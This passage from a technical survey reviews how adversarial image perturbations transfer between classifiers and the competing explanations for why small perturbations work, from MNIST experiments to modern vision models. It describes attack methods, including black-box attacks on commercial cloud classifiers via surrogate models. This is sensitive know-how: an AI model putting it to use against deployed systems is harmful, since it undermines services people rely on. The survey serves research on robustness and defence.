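| Autoencoder (0.086) | 23.4% | 16% | 24.8% | 9.4% | 6.6% | 100% |
| *Unaltered training images* | 6.7% | 10% | 21.2% | 0% | 0% | 0.57% |

Examples made for the 100-100-10 network fooled the 200-200-10 network 6.6% of the time. All of that is transfer, because the larger network makes no mistakes on the unaltered training images. The first linear model misclassified 28.9% of the same examples, but it already misclassified 6.7% of the unaltered images, so transfer accounts for about 22 percentage points. The third linear model misclassified 21.1% of the examples and 21.2% of the unaltered images, so there was no transfer to that model.

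The highest transfer rates come from the sources with the largest distortions. Examples made for the third linear model fooled both two-layer networks almost half the time, but they are 2.4 times as distorted as the 100-100-10 network's own examples. Distortion size alone does not explain the high rates, since that network's error rate was only 5% on images with random noise of standard deviation 0.3. Among the three models with hidden layers, whose distortions were smaller, the average transfer rate was 7.9%.

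Nearly all the printed rates match a whole number of images out of 256, so the test may have used about that many. If so, 6.6% would be 17 images, and differences of a few points would mean little.

### Networks trained on different images

For the second test, Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves of 30,000, A and B. They trained a 100-100-10 network and a 123-456-10 network on A, and another 100-100-10 network on B. Each network misclassified about 2% of the unaltered test images. The researchers then built adversarial examples from the test images and ran the test twice, first with minimum distortions, which averaged about 0.06, and then with every distortion scaled up to 0.1.

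| Source | Target | Minimum distortion | Scaled to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100-100-10, half A | 123-456-10, half A | 26.2% | 98% |
| 123-456-10, half A | 100-100-10, half A | 6.25% | 96% |
| 100-100-10, half A | 100-100-10, half B | 5.9% | 43% |
| 123-456-10, half A | 100-100-10, half B | 5.1% | 22% |
| 100-100-10, half B | 100-100-10, half A | 8.2% | 27% |
| 100-100-10, half B | 123-456-10, half A | 8.2% | 50% |
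| *Random noise of the same size* | *All three networks* | 2.2% to 2.6% | 2.6% to 2.8% |

The paper's formula for the scaled images cannot be right as printed:

$$x + 0.1\,\frac{x'-x}{\lVert x'-x\rVert_2} .$$

Dividing by the L2 norm gives every perturbation an L2 norm of 0.1. On an image of 784 pixels, that is an RMS distortion of $0.1/28 = 0.0036$, about a seventeenth of the original and less than one 8-bit step. The denominator must be the RMS distortion instead, which gives an L2 norm of 2.8. The results support this reading, because each source still misclassified all of its own examples after the scaling. Shrinking minimum-distance perturbations to a seventeenth of their size would have restored the correct label on nearly every image. (The paper also calls the change from 0.06 to 0.1 an increase of 40%, but it is 67%.)

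Szegedy and colleagues write that "a relatively large fraction" of examples fool networks with other architectures or training sets. This overstates the result for minimum-distance examples and disjoint training halves, where only 5.1% to 8.2% transferred, although those rates are two to four times the rates for noise. The phrase fits the scaled examples much better. The researchers also say that the examples become considerably less effective when the training sets do not overlap.

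### Direction and length

Linear models show why a little extra length helps so much. Suppose two linear classifiers have weight vectors that meet at an angle $\theta$, and an image lies at distance $d$ from the source's boundary and $d'$ from the target's. A perturbation of length $t$ along the source's weight vector moves the image only $t\cos\theta$ towards the target's boundary, so it fools the target when

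$$t\cos\theta > d' .$$

A minimum-distance attack stops at $t = d$. If the two models' boundaries are equally far away, this perturbation reaches the second boundary only if the weight vectors point in exactly the same direction. Making the perturbation 67% longer, as in the 2013 test, is enough to cross the second boundary whenever $\cos\theta$ exceeds 0.6, which means the angle between the vectors is less than about 53 degrees.

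This does not explain why separately trained models have similar directions of attack. Goodfellow and colleagues suggest that networks trained by current methods all resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data. That classifier learns nearly the same weights from different subsets of the data, because learning algorithms generalise.

If this is right, models should agree on the wrong label as well as on which images they misclassify. The researchers tested this by showing two shallow models MNIST examples that had fooled a deep maxout network. Softmax regression gave the same wrong label as the maxout network on 54.6% of these examples, and a radial-basis network did so on 16.0%. These figures partly reflect how often each shallow model made a mistake. Among the examples each shallow model also got wrong, softmax regression shared the maxout network's label 84.6% of the time and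 the radial-basis network 54.3%. Dividing each model's first figure by its second gives its transfer rate, about 65% for softmax regression and 29% for the radial-basis network.

Two models would agree 11% of the time if their mistakes were spread evenly over the nine wrong digits, but a 4 looks more like a 9 than like a 0, so even models with unrelated weights would probably agree more often. The radial-basis network's 54.3% may partly come from such resemblances, although Goodfellow and colleagues take its similar agreement with softmax regression (53.6%) as a sign that it behaves partly like a linear model. The gap between 84.6% and 54.3% is better evidence for their account, which they say explains a significant share of transferred mistakes but not all. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) instead links transfer to how similarly two models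 arrange their features internally.

Shared mistakes also limit the benefit of combining models. Goodfellow and colleagues trained an ensemble of twelve maxout networks from different random starting points. FGSM examples with $\epsilon = 0.25$ fooled the ensemble 91.1% of the time when computed from all twelve networks, and 87.9% of the time when computed from only one.

### Transfer between model families

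Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) made the widest early comparison in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, using MNIST and five kinds of model: a convolutional network, logistic regression, a linear support vector machine, a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour rule.

Papernot and colleagues first tested transfer within each family by training five models of each kind on separate sets of 10,000 images. More than 94% of adversarial examples transferred between logistic regression models, and at least 49% transferred between deep networks. The other three families were more resistant. These rates are much higher than the 5% to 8% that Szegedy and colleagues found for networks with no training images in common, probably because the perturbations were much larger. Papernot and colleagues used FGSM with a limit of 0.3 per pixel and adjusted their attacks until nearly every example fooled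 the model it was made from.

To test transfer between model families, they trained one model of each kind on 50,000 images and limited FGSM perturbations to 0.25. Examples made for logistic regression fooled the support vector machine 91.43% of the time, the decision tree 87.42%, and a majority-vote ensemble of the five models 44.14%. The deep network was the hardest to fool, with error rates between 0.82% and 38.27% depending on which model the examples were made for, and the decision tree was the easiest, at 47.20% to 89.29%.

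The result for the support vector machine fits the idea of similar weights well, since it and logistic regression are both linear models trained on the same digits. The result for the tree is harder to interpret, because changes of up to 0.25 to every pixel may cross many of the tree's thresholds regardless of their signs. The comparison does not include random noise, so we cannot tell how much of the 87% depends on the direction of the perturbation. Examples made for the tree are not comparable with the rest, because their average change was only about a tenth as large.

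The study shows that changes that preserve a digit's label can transfer between model families. Perturbations of this size are plainly visible on MNIST digits, so the study doesn't establish whether imperceptible ones also transfer.

Papernot and colleagues also attacked classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google without knowing how they worked. They sent 800 queries to each service, trained a logistic regression surrogate on the outputs and made adversarial examples against the surrogate. Amazon's classifier misclassified 96.19% of them and Google's misclassified 88.94%.

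### Why a larger margin helps

An attacker can also make an example more likely to transfer by making the source model misclassify it with more confidence. Carlini and Wagner tested this with their parameter $\kappa$, the minimum amount by which the wrong label's logit must exceed every other logit. They trained two MNIST networks on separate halves of the training data, made examples for one and tested them on the other. The transfer rate rose linearly as $\kappa$ went from 0 to 20 and then levelled off near 100%.

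With $\kappa = 0$, the search stops at the source's boundary, so a slight difference in where the target's boundary lies can determine whether the image fools the target too. A larger $\kappa$ moves the image further past the source's boundary, which makes it more likely to have crossed the target's as well. Transfer kept improving up to a lead of 20, although the source's confidence is already close to 100% at a lead of 10.

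Transfer to a network trained with defensive distillation reached 100% only at $\kappa = 40$, but that was enough for an attacker to defeat the defence without using the distilled network's gradients.

Raising $\kappa$ also makes the perturbation larger, so this experiment does not separate the effect of confidence from that of size. *FlyHack* (2026) measured the effect of size more directly, on 50 networks built to match the wiring of a fly's visual system. Perturbations scaled to the minimum needed to fool each source network transferred to other networks in the group 15% of the time, compared with 61% for perturbations of a fixed size. For ordinary convolutional networks as large as the fly networks, the rates were 29% and 50%, but each rate comes from only 24 trials.

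### Modern image models

For a fixed perturbation size, making the source model more wrong does not always make the image better at fooling other models. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compares more than 100 transfer attacks. The table shows four of them on 1,000 photographs, with an L-infinity limit of 16/255 and ResNet-50 as the source. ResNet-50, VGG-16 and Inception-v3 are convolutional networks. ViT and Swin are vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate to one another.

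| Attack on ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 49.2% | 54.6% | 32.8% | 11.9% | 19.4% |
| FGSM, ten smaller steps | 99.6% | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% | 15.7% |
| Ten steps with momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% | 28.1% |
| OPS | 99.8% | 98.8% | 98.7% | 90.6% | 96.3% |

Taking ten steps instead of one doubled the success rate on ResNet-50 but reduced it on every other model in the table. Wang, Ge and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, in which the extra steps exploit details of the source model that other models do not share. Momentum, which carries over part of each earlier step, reduces the problem. OPS, the strongest attack here, combines gradients from many randomly transformed versions of the image, so the perturbation depends less on any one detail of the source model.

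These rates probably include ordinary mistakes. In the same benchmark, an adversarially trained target had an error rate of 39.7% to 40.6% under the first three attacks. The similar rates suggest that the model would have misclassified most of the images it got wrong even without an attack.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, avoid this problem by using 500 images that every model in the comparison classifies correctly. They made adversarial examples for ResNet-50 and tested them on three other modern networks. At 16/255, a plain iterative attack transferred 6.2% of the time on average, while OPS transferred 71.9% of the time. At 4/255, the rates fell to 2.8% and 14.3%, although both attacks still fooled ResNet-50 on more than 96% of images. The researchers argue that tests at 16/255 overstate transfer, because such large distortions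 can spoil an image for any model. But the plain attack's low transfer rate at 16/255 suggests that size alone does little damage to these networks, so most of OPS's success must depend on the pattern of the perturbation.

Getting a second model to give a particular wrong label is much harder. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) describes a 2017 study by Liu and colleagues in which targeted examples rarely kept their target label on another model. In tests by Wang, Zheng and colleagues, the best average targeted transfer rate was 11.7% at 16/255 and 0.3% at 4/255. Wang, Ge and colleagues ran targeted attacks for 300 steps, and their best method produced the chosen label on 80.5% of images for VGG-16 and 41.5% for ViT.

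Adversarial images often transfer better between models with similar architectures. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), a study of medical images, reports transfer rates of 91.1% to 93.4% between vision transformers and 72% to 82.4% between convolutional networks. But different training can prevent transfer even when the architecture is the same. When Wang, Zheng and colleagues made adversarial examples for an ordinary ResNet-50 with a perturbation limit of 4/255, only 0.4% of them fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50.

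Adversarially trained networks can also be unusually good sources of transferable attacks. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) attacked ImageNet models at 16/255 and measured the targets' remaining accuracy. Lower accuracy means more transfer.

| Source's training | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.88% | 48.09% |
| Adversarial | 26.58% | 13.16% |

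The adversarially trained targets classified only about 59% to 69% of unaltered images correctly. Images made with ordinary source models therefore lowered their accuracy by somewhat under 20 percentage points, and images made with adversarially trained sources lowered it by about 50. Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarial training makes networks rely on whole parts of an object, such as a bird's head or legs, which other models use too. Gaziv and colleagues found that large perturbations made with such networks can change which animal people see, so some of these images may no longer belong to their original class.

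The advantage also depends on the size of the perturbation and on the models. At a perturbation size of 4/255, Wang, Zheng and colleagues found an average transfer rate of only 5.8% between adversarially trained networks of different architectures. In the MNIST experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues, the adversarially trained maxout network seems to have been a poor source of transferable examples. Its FGSM examples fooled the ordinary network 40.9% of the time, while examples made for one ordinary network fooled the ensemble of twelve 87.9% of the time.

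## Why small perturbations work: the competing explanations

Researchers agree that small perturbations fool deep networks but disagree about why. The argument from summed weights does not fully explain why a trained network's decision boundary lies so close to ordinary photographs. Researchers have proposed explanations based on the shape of the misclassified regions, the geometry of high-dimensional space, the training data and the way networks store what they learn.

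### Rare pockets

Szegedy and colleagues were puzzled that a network could do well on new test images when almost every one of them had a misclassified image right next to it. They suggested that such images are so rare that a test set practically never contains one, but so finely scattered that one lies near almost every test image. They compared these images to the rational numbers. A real number drawn at random is irrational with probability 1, yet there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to it.

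Tanay and Griffin turned the analogy into a classifier that sorts numbers into positive and negative, correctly for every irrational number and wrongly for every rational one. It makes no mistakes on random test numbers, yet every number has misclassified numbers arbitrarily close to it. A classifier can therefore be highly accurate and still be fragile around every input. But Tanay and Griffin ask why training would produce such a strange rule, and the 2013 paper offers no mechanism beyond the networks' strong nonlinearity.

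The analogy cannot hold literally for a neural network. Because its outputs change continuously, every confidently misclassified image lies in a region of images with the same wrong label. These regions could still be tiny, but the evidence suggests that many are broad. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved a digit along the FGSM direction, the wrong labels persisted over long distances. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports that, for every class tested, typical images of pure noise were close to an image that an ordinary network confidently assigned to that class.

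Pockets are also not needed to explain why random sampling misses adversarial examples. Random sampling would miss them even if the decision boundary were flat and close to the image, because a random step in thousands of dimensions hardly moves the image towards the boundary.

### How far each layer can stretch a difference

The 2013 paper's limits on how far each AlexNet layer can stretch the difference between two inputs are Lipschitz bounds. The bound $L_k$ for a layer $\phi_k$ satisfies, for any input $x$ and any change $r$,

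$$\lVert\phi_k(x)-\phi_k(x+r)\rVert \le L_k\lVert r\rVert .$$

For a fully connected layer, $L_k$ is the largest singular value of the weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. ReLU and max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small patch, never increase the distance between two inputs. For a convolutional layer, the researchers used a Fourier transform to split it into a small matrix for each spatial frequency, and took the largest singular value among these matrices.

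| AlexNet layer | Conv. 1 | Conv. 2 | Conv. 3 | Conv. 4 | Conv. 5 | Full 1 | Full 2 | Full 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bound | 2.75 | 10 | 7 | 7.5 | 11 | 3.12 | 4 | 4 |

The product is about 793,000, so the gap between two logits can shrink by at most $\sqrt2\times 793{,}000$ per unit of L2 distance. If the correct label leads by 10 logits, it is certain to stay the same only when the perturbation's L2 norm is below 0.000009. The ostrich perturbations had a norm of roughly 2.5 with pixels scaled from 0 to 1, more than 250,000 times as large.

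The true amplification is probably far smaller than the product. To match the product, a perturbation would have to lie, at every layer, along the direction that layer stretches most, without any ReLU unit setting part of it to zero. A large bound therefore does not prove that a network is fragile. Szegedy and colleagues still proposed penalising large bounds during training, because small ones would rule out adversarial examples within a known distance.

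### A boundary that leans towards the data

Tanay and Griffin proposed a mechanism that requires neither pockets nor nonlinearity. Real images occupy only a thin part of image space, differing greatly from one another in some directions and hardly at all in others. A boundary that tilts steeply along a direction in which the data hardly vary can still separate the classes, but it will pass very close to every image.

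Suppose images have two values, $x_1$ and $x_2$, where $x_1$ is 1 for one class and −1 for the other, and $x_2$ is always 0. A classifier that uses the sign of $x_1$ is always right, and so is one that uses the sign of $x_1+10x_2$. An attacker has to move the image $(1,0)$ a distance of 1 to fool the first classifier, but only $1/\sqrt{101}$, or about 0.1, to fool the second. Nearly all of that smaller movement is in $x_2$, which carries no information about the class.

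Tanay and Griffin measure the tilt by the angle between the classifier's weight vector and the line joining the two classes' average images. In the example, the angle is 0 degrees for the first classifier and 84 degrees for the second. If the boundary crosses that line halfway, its distance from each average image is proportional to the cosine of the angle. Tilting the boundary doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy. For normally distributed data with a variance of 1 in one direction and one millionth in another, tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes the classifier's label for only 0.2% of inputs.

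They had three objections to the explanation from summed weights. The first was that a larger image increases both the effect of the perturbation and the score it has to overcome. They enlarged MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200 and trained a linear support vector machine on each size. Fooling 99% of the digits took a perturbation with an L2 norm of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones, an RMS distortion of about 0.16 in both cases. This shows that more pixels alone need not make a model more fragile. However, the extra pixels came from interpolation, so an enlarged digit lines up with the weights as well as the original did. If the score grew more slowly than the number of pixels, it would be easier to overturn in a large image.

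Second, some linear classifiers have no adversarial examples. In one artificial task, the left half of every image is random noise, and the right half is black for one class and white for the other. A linear support vector machine learns to ignore the noise. An attacker has to turn the right half grey to reach the decision boundary, and a person would then find the image ambiguous too.

Their third objection is that perturbations for linear models look different from those for deep networks. On MNIST, the perturbations for linear models are plainly visible and resemble an average 3 minus an average 7, while the one that made GoogLeNet classify a panda as a gibbon looks like faint noise.

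A tilted decision boundary can make a linear model vulnerable to barely visible perturbations. When 5% of the images in the black-and-white task were replaced with pure noise, a classifier that tolerated some training errors had a tilt of only 3 degrees. A classifier that had to fit every training image, including the noise, had a tilt of 87 degrees, and barely visible, noise-like perturbations fooled it. On the MNIST digits, the tilt rose from 4 degrees with the strongest of seven penalties on large weights to 83 degrees with the weakest. Test error was lowest at an intermediate penalty.

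They concluded that the most striking adversarial examples are a symptom of overfitting, and suggested the same might be true of deep networks. Their own results complicate this even for linear models. When they rescaled each pixel before training, the support vector machine became slightly more accurate on new digits, with a test error of 1.2%, but its tilt was 86 degrees. After a stronger rescaling that gave every direction in the data equal variance, the test error was 1.5% and a perturbation of about $10^{-18}$ could change the label.

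Tanay and Griffin tested only linear classifiers, so their explanation remains a hypothesis for deep networks. Overfitting to one training set also would not explain why some adversarial examples fool networks trained on entirely different images. Salvatore and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Stutz, Hein and Schiele, which found adversarial examples both inside and outside the thin region that real images occupy.

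### Is fragility inevitable in high dimensions?

Several groups of mathematicians have tried to prove that any classifier of high-dimensional data must be fragile. Their proofs use concentration of measure, the fact that in many high-dimensional spaces nearly every point is close to any set that fills at least half the space.

In a random noise image, each of the $n$ pixel values is uniformly random between 0 and 1. If a classifier's boundary is at an average brightness of one half, the typical distance from such an image to the boundary is about 0.29, however large $n$ is. Two random images are about $\sqrt{n/6}$ apart, or 22.6 for images the size of those in CIFAR-10. Almost every image is therefore much closer to the boundary than to other images.

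Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, review these proofs. The earliest, by Gilmer and colleagues, concerns points on two concentric spheres. Mahloujifar and colleagues covered any sufficiently concentrated distribution, but only for classifiers that already make some mistakes. Shafahi and colleagues removed that restriction. In their setting, images from each class are spread over the cube $[0,1]^n$ with a density no higher than $U$ anywhere, and the classifier assigns the class less than half of the cube. A random image of the class is then either already misclassified or within an L2 distance $\epsilon$ of an image with another label, with probability at least

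$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon}.$$

If a class is spread evenly over a third of the cube, $U$ is 3, and the probability at $\epsilon = 1$ is at least 97.9%. For an ImageNet image, a perturbation with an L2 norm of 1 has an RMS distortion of 0.0026, which is less than one brightness step.

Real classes seem to fill far less than a third of the cube. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated their volumes by drawing the smallest box around each class, with its sides along the main directions of variation in the data. For photographs of vegetable seeds at 32 by 32 pixels, the average volume was $e^{-0.80n}$. This makes $U$ at least $e^{0.80n}$, and the bound stays below zero until the RMS distortion reaches about 0.5, half the range from black to white. At 96 by 96 pixels, the volume was $e^{-2.91n}$, and the bound becomes useful only at a distortion of about 0.96. These volumes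 are rough estimates, because the researchers made most of the images by flipping, cropping and filtering a few hundred originals. But they are so far below a third that the proof seems uninformative for natural images.

Such compact classes are necessary for a robust classifier, according to a theorem by Pal and colleagues that the 2026 paper uses, but they do not guarantee robustness. The researchers therefore measured how fragility changes with resolution. They trained 192 networks on three sets of pictures, each shrunk to four sizes between 64 by 64 and 400 by 400 pixels. For each network, they recorded the mean squared distortion an attack needed to fool it on 90% of the images. This distortion generally fell as resolution rose. For an adversarially trained EfficientNet on the seed photographs, the corresponding RMS distortion dropped from 6.6 brightness steps to 1.2.

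Whether the larger images are easier to attack depends on the norm used to measure the perturbation. They have 39 times as many values, but for the same EfficientNet the perturbation's L2 norm rose only slightly, from about 2.9 to 3.2. The perturbation became harder to see because the attack spread a similar L2 norm over more pixels. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the trend comes from geometry and the data or from the design of the networks.

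### A theorem about convolutional networks

Proofs about particular kinds of network don't need assumptions about how the images are distributed. Bubeck and colleagues, and then Montanari and Wu, showed that a short gradient step changes the answer of a fully connected network with random weights. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, February 2026) extended this result to convolutional networks.

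The theorem concerns networks that choose between two classes by the sign of a single output. Their weights are drawn at random from a normal distribution, as they would be just before training. The number of layers is fixed, the number of channels (filter outputs at each position) must not grow much from one layer to the next, and the activation function must be smooth, which excludes ReLU but allows rounded versions of it. For any fixed input with values between -1 and 1, a single gradient step of constant length then changes the predicted class with probability at least 95%. If most input values are not close to zero, that length is of order $\lVert x\rVert_2/\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of values. For a 224 by 224 pixel colour image with values around 0.5, this is about 0.5 times an unspecified constant.

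The proof has three steps. With high probability, the output is at most some constant $a$ in size, the gradient is at least $C$ long, and the gradient changes by no more than $C/3$ within a distance of $2a/C$. Anyone who follows the gradient for that distance therefore changes the output by at least

$$\frac{2a}{C}\times\frac{2C}{3}=\frac{4a}{3},$$

which is more than $a$ and so enough to reverse the sign. (A single straight step of constant length also works, but takes a more technical argument.) No method can do much better in general, since even a random linear classifier needs a perturbation of order $\lVert x\rVert_2/\sqrt d$.

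An untrained network's output is close to zero and unrelated to what the image shows, so reversing its sign is not a mistake in the usual sense. Training could increase the output, reshape the gradient or both. The theorem's limit on channels is another obstacle to applying it to real networks, which tend to widen sharply at the start. AlexNet, for example, goes from 3 colour values per pixel to 96 channels in its first layer. Still, the theorem shows that the architecture alone offers no protection, so any robustness has to come from training.

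### How much of image space looks like a cat to a network?

Salvatore and colleagues turned from the dimension of the images to the dimension of what a network accepts. For each class $c$, they consider all possible images to which the network gives that label with more than 90% confidence:

$$\{x\in[0,1]^D : p(c\mid x)>0.9\}.$$

To sample this set, they start with an image whose pixel values are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. They take gradient steps that raise the probability of the chosen class, reset any value that leaves the valid range, and stop as soon as confidence passes 90%. They repeat this from many starting points.

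They measure the dimension of the resulting images in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances $\lambda_j$ of the samples along their main directions:

$$d_{\text{PR}}=\frac{\left(\sum_j\lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}.$$

Three equal variances give a dimension of 3, while variances of 10, 1 and 1 give 1.4, because most of the variation is in one direction. The second measure compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, which become more similar as the dimension grows. When the dimension is very high and samples are limited, this measure gives only a lower limit on the dimension.

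| CIFAR-10, average over classes | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images | about 10 | about 20 |
| Ordinary WideResNet | about 3,060 of 3,072 | at least 500 |
| Most robust networks tested | about 250 | about 150 |

On ImageNet, with a threshold of 80%, the participation ratio for an ordinary ResNet-50 was over 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for natural images. CLIP gave similar results with captions in place of classes. Even the set of images matching a caption of random letters was as high-dimensional as the set matching "a photo of a bedroom", and samples from both looked like noise.

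Salvatore and colleagues argue that a set with so many dimensions fills so much of image space that every image must lie close to it. They illustrate this with a $d$-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random in a cube of $D$ dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid is roughly

$$\frac{D-d}{6}+\max\left(0,\ \sqrt{d/6}-R\right)^2,$$

where $R$ is the ellipsoid's typical radius. In their simulation with $D=3{,}072$, the squared distance fell from about 500 for a thin ellipsoid to about 50 for one with the full number of dimensions. That is still a length of about 7, though, four times the longest perturbation that the usual limit of 8/255 allows. The model accounts for a large drop in distance, but not for distances as short as those in real attacks.

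They then tested 18 CIFAR-10 networks, most of them from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of networks trained to resist attacks. A network's robust accuracy is the share of test images it still classifies correctly under strong attacks within a fixed limit. Networks with higher robust accuracy had sets that were lower in dimension and further from random noise. The most robust networks produced a few samples that people could recognise as a horse, a dog or a deer, and these came from the classes with the lowest dimension.

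The relationship between lower dimension and robustness is a correlation, since nobody trained a network to have a lower dimension and then checked whether it became more robust. Nearly all the robust networks had adversarial training, which could lower the dimension and raise robust accuracy independently. One network with a robust accuracy of 43% still had a participation ratio of 3,016 for frogs, so considerable robustness is possible with almost no reduction in dimension for some classes.

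The sampling method also partly determines the result. Uniform noise has a participation ratio of 3,072. If a network reaches 90% confidence after a very small change to the noise, the samples are still nearly noise, so their participation ratio must also be close to 3,072. A high measured dimension and a short distance from noise then largely measure the same thing. Strictly, the full set of images above 90% confidence always has 3,072 dimensions, because a small enough change to any image in the set keeps it there. The participation ratio describes how evenly the samples spread out, not how many dimensions the set has.

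The distances still show how small a change can make an ordinary network confident about a meaningless picture. When the researchers repeated the search for trucks, starting from photographs of other objects instead of noise, the distances were slightly shorter and the networks ranked in nearly the same order.

### Patterns that predict the label but break easily

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that a perturbation contains real information about the wrong class, a possibility these geometric accounts do not address. Photographs have faint patterns that people do not notice but that help to predict the label, and training a network only for accuracy does not discourage it from using them. The brightness clue in Fawzi and colleagues' line task is one such pattern.

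In their definition, a feature is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With labels $y=\pm1$, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst allowed perturbation:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[y\,f(x)\right]\ge\rho>0, \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\delta\in\Delta} y\,f(x+\delta)\right]\ge\gamma>0 .$$

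A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second.

To test whether networks learn such features, Ilyas and colleagues chose a different class as the target for each CIFAR-10 training image and added a small perturbation that made an ordinary network give the target label. They then relabelled each image with its target, so a picture of a dog might be labelled "cat", and to a person the whole training set looked mislabelled. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with their true labels.

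| Training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Accuracy on a reduced version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, targets fixed by the original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most surprising because all training images of a given class, such as dogs, had the same wrong label. A network that learned from the visible dogs would give test dogs that label too, and would score below 10%. To reach 43.7%, the network must have learned mostly from the perturbations, and the patterns it learned must also occur in ordinary photographs. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that perturbations exploit only accidents of one network or overfitting to its training set.

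The explanation also accounts for why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since networks trained on similar photographs would learn similar features. Ilyas and colleagues used a ResNet-50 to make the relabelled images with fixed targets, then trained five architectures on them. Architectures that learned more from these images were also easier to fool with adversarial examples made against a ResNet-50.

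But Preetum Nakkiran, in a reply to the paper, built non-transferable perturbations, which fool one network but not others trained the same way, and found that a network could not learn the true classes from them. Ilyas and colleagues accept that adversarial examples may have other causes. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026), Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated both experiments on CIFAR-10. Ordinary perturbations gave test accuracies of 62.0% with random targets and 33.4% with fixed ones, while non-transferable perturbations gave 11.3% and 7.8%.

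Crawford and colleagues call the second kind adversarial bugs. To find out how common these bugs are, the researchers attacked one network and compared the outputs of four other identically trained networks on each image before and after the perturbation. If those four outputs hardly changed, the perturbation had probably exploited a quirk of the attacked network. An example counts as a bug in the table if the change was less than a tenth of the usual difference between images of the two classes. This cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, because the researchers expect a continuous range between the two kinds.

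| L-infinity limit | Share of successful attacks that were bugs |
|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% |

The smallest perturbations, which most closely resemble those of 2013, therefore depend heavily on quirks of a single network. Attacks at 8/255 almost always use features that other networks share. Examples that exploit such quirks are also less stable. After random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes, 95% of ordinary adversarial examples kept the target label, while 86% of examples built not to transfer reverted to the original label.

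Sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that favours weights whose loss changes little when the weights shift slightly, cut the share of bugs at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8%. The perturbation needed to alter shared features averaged 0.013 per pixel with or without this method, but adversarial training raised it to 0.051. The two weaknesses respond differently to training, which is good evidence that they are separate.

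Researchers also disagree about whether robust features can be isolated. Ilyas and colleagues built a training set meant to contain only features that an adversarially trained network uses, and reported that ordinary training on it gave a fairly robust network. In Crawford and colleagues' replication, such a network classified 42.2% of images correctly under attack at 3/255, compared with 3.7% for an ordinary network. At 8/255, its accuracy was 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for the adversarially trained network. They found that the new network again relied on fragile features. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) similarly argues that fragile features can be entangled with robust ones, and *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether fragile features are as useful as natural image features.

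### More features than dimensions

A network often has to represent more features than it has dimensions in a layer. It can do so by giving each feature a direction and letting the directions overlap, an arrangement called superposition. If feature $i$ has strength $a_i$ and a direction $v_i$ of length 1, the network reads feature $j$ as

$$v_j\cdot\sum_i a_i v_i = a_j+\sum_{i\ne j}a_i\,(v_i\cdot v_j).$$

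The last sum is interference, which is usually small because few features are active in any one image. But an attacker can activate many at once. If 100 features each overlap with the target by 0.1, raising each by 0.05 raises the reading of the target by 0.5, although no single feature changes much. Since those features may have nothing to do with the target class, the perturbation looks like noise to a person.

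Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on small networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. When fewer features were active at a time, the networks packed more features into those units and generally became easier to attack. Adversarial training reduced this packing. In the networks they compared, average interference between features was about twice as high without adversarial training as with it.

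In a full-sized network, Gorton and Lewis could test only whether adversarial training reduces superposition, not whether changing superposition affects robustness, because no one knows how to set the amount of superposition directly. They used sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a network's activations from a few features at a time and should do worse when there is more superposition. The autoencoders rebuilt the activations of adversarially trained ResNet-18s more accurately than those of an ordinary one. Gorton and Lewis see no plausible cause other than reduced superposition, but adversarial training could also make activations simpler in some other way.

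Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, designed a task in which they could calculate the true label after any perturbation. Each input contains several numbers as evidence for each class, and the correct class is the one with the largest total. A linear network compresses the input into $m$ hidden values and then computes scores for $k$ classes. To move an input from class $j$ to class $l$, the best perturbation under an L2 limit is

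$$\delta\propto W_e^\top(w_l-w_j),$$

where $W_e$ is the matrix that compresses the input and $w_j$ and $w_l$ are the directions from which the network reads the two classes.

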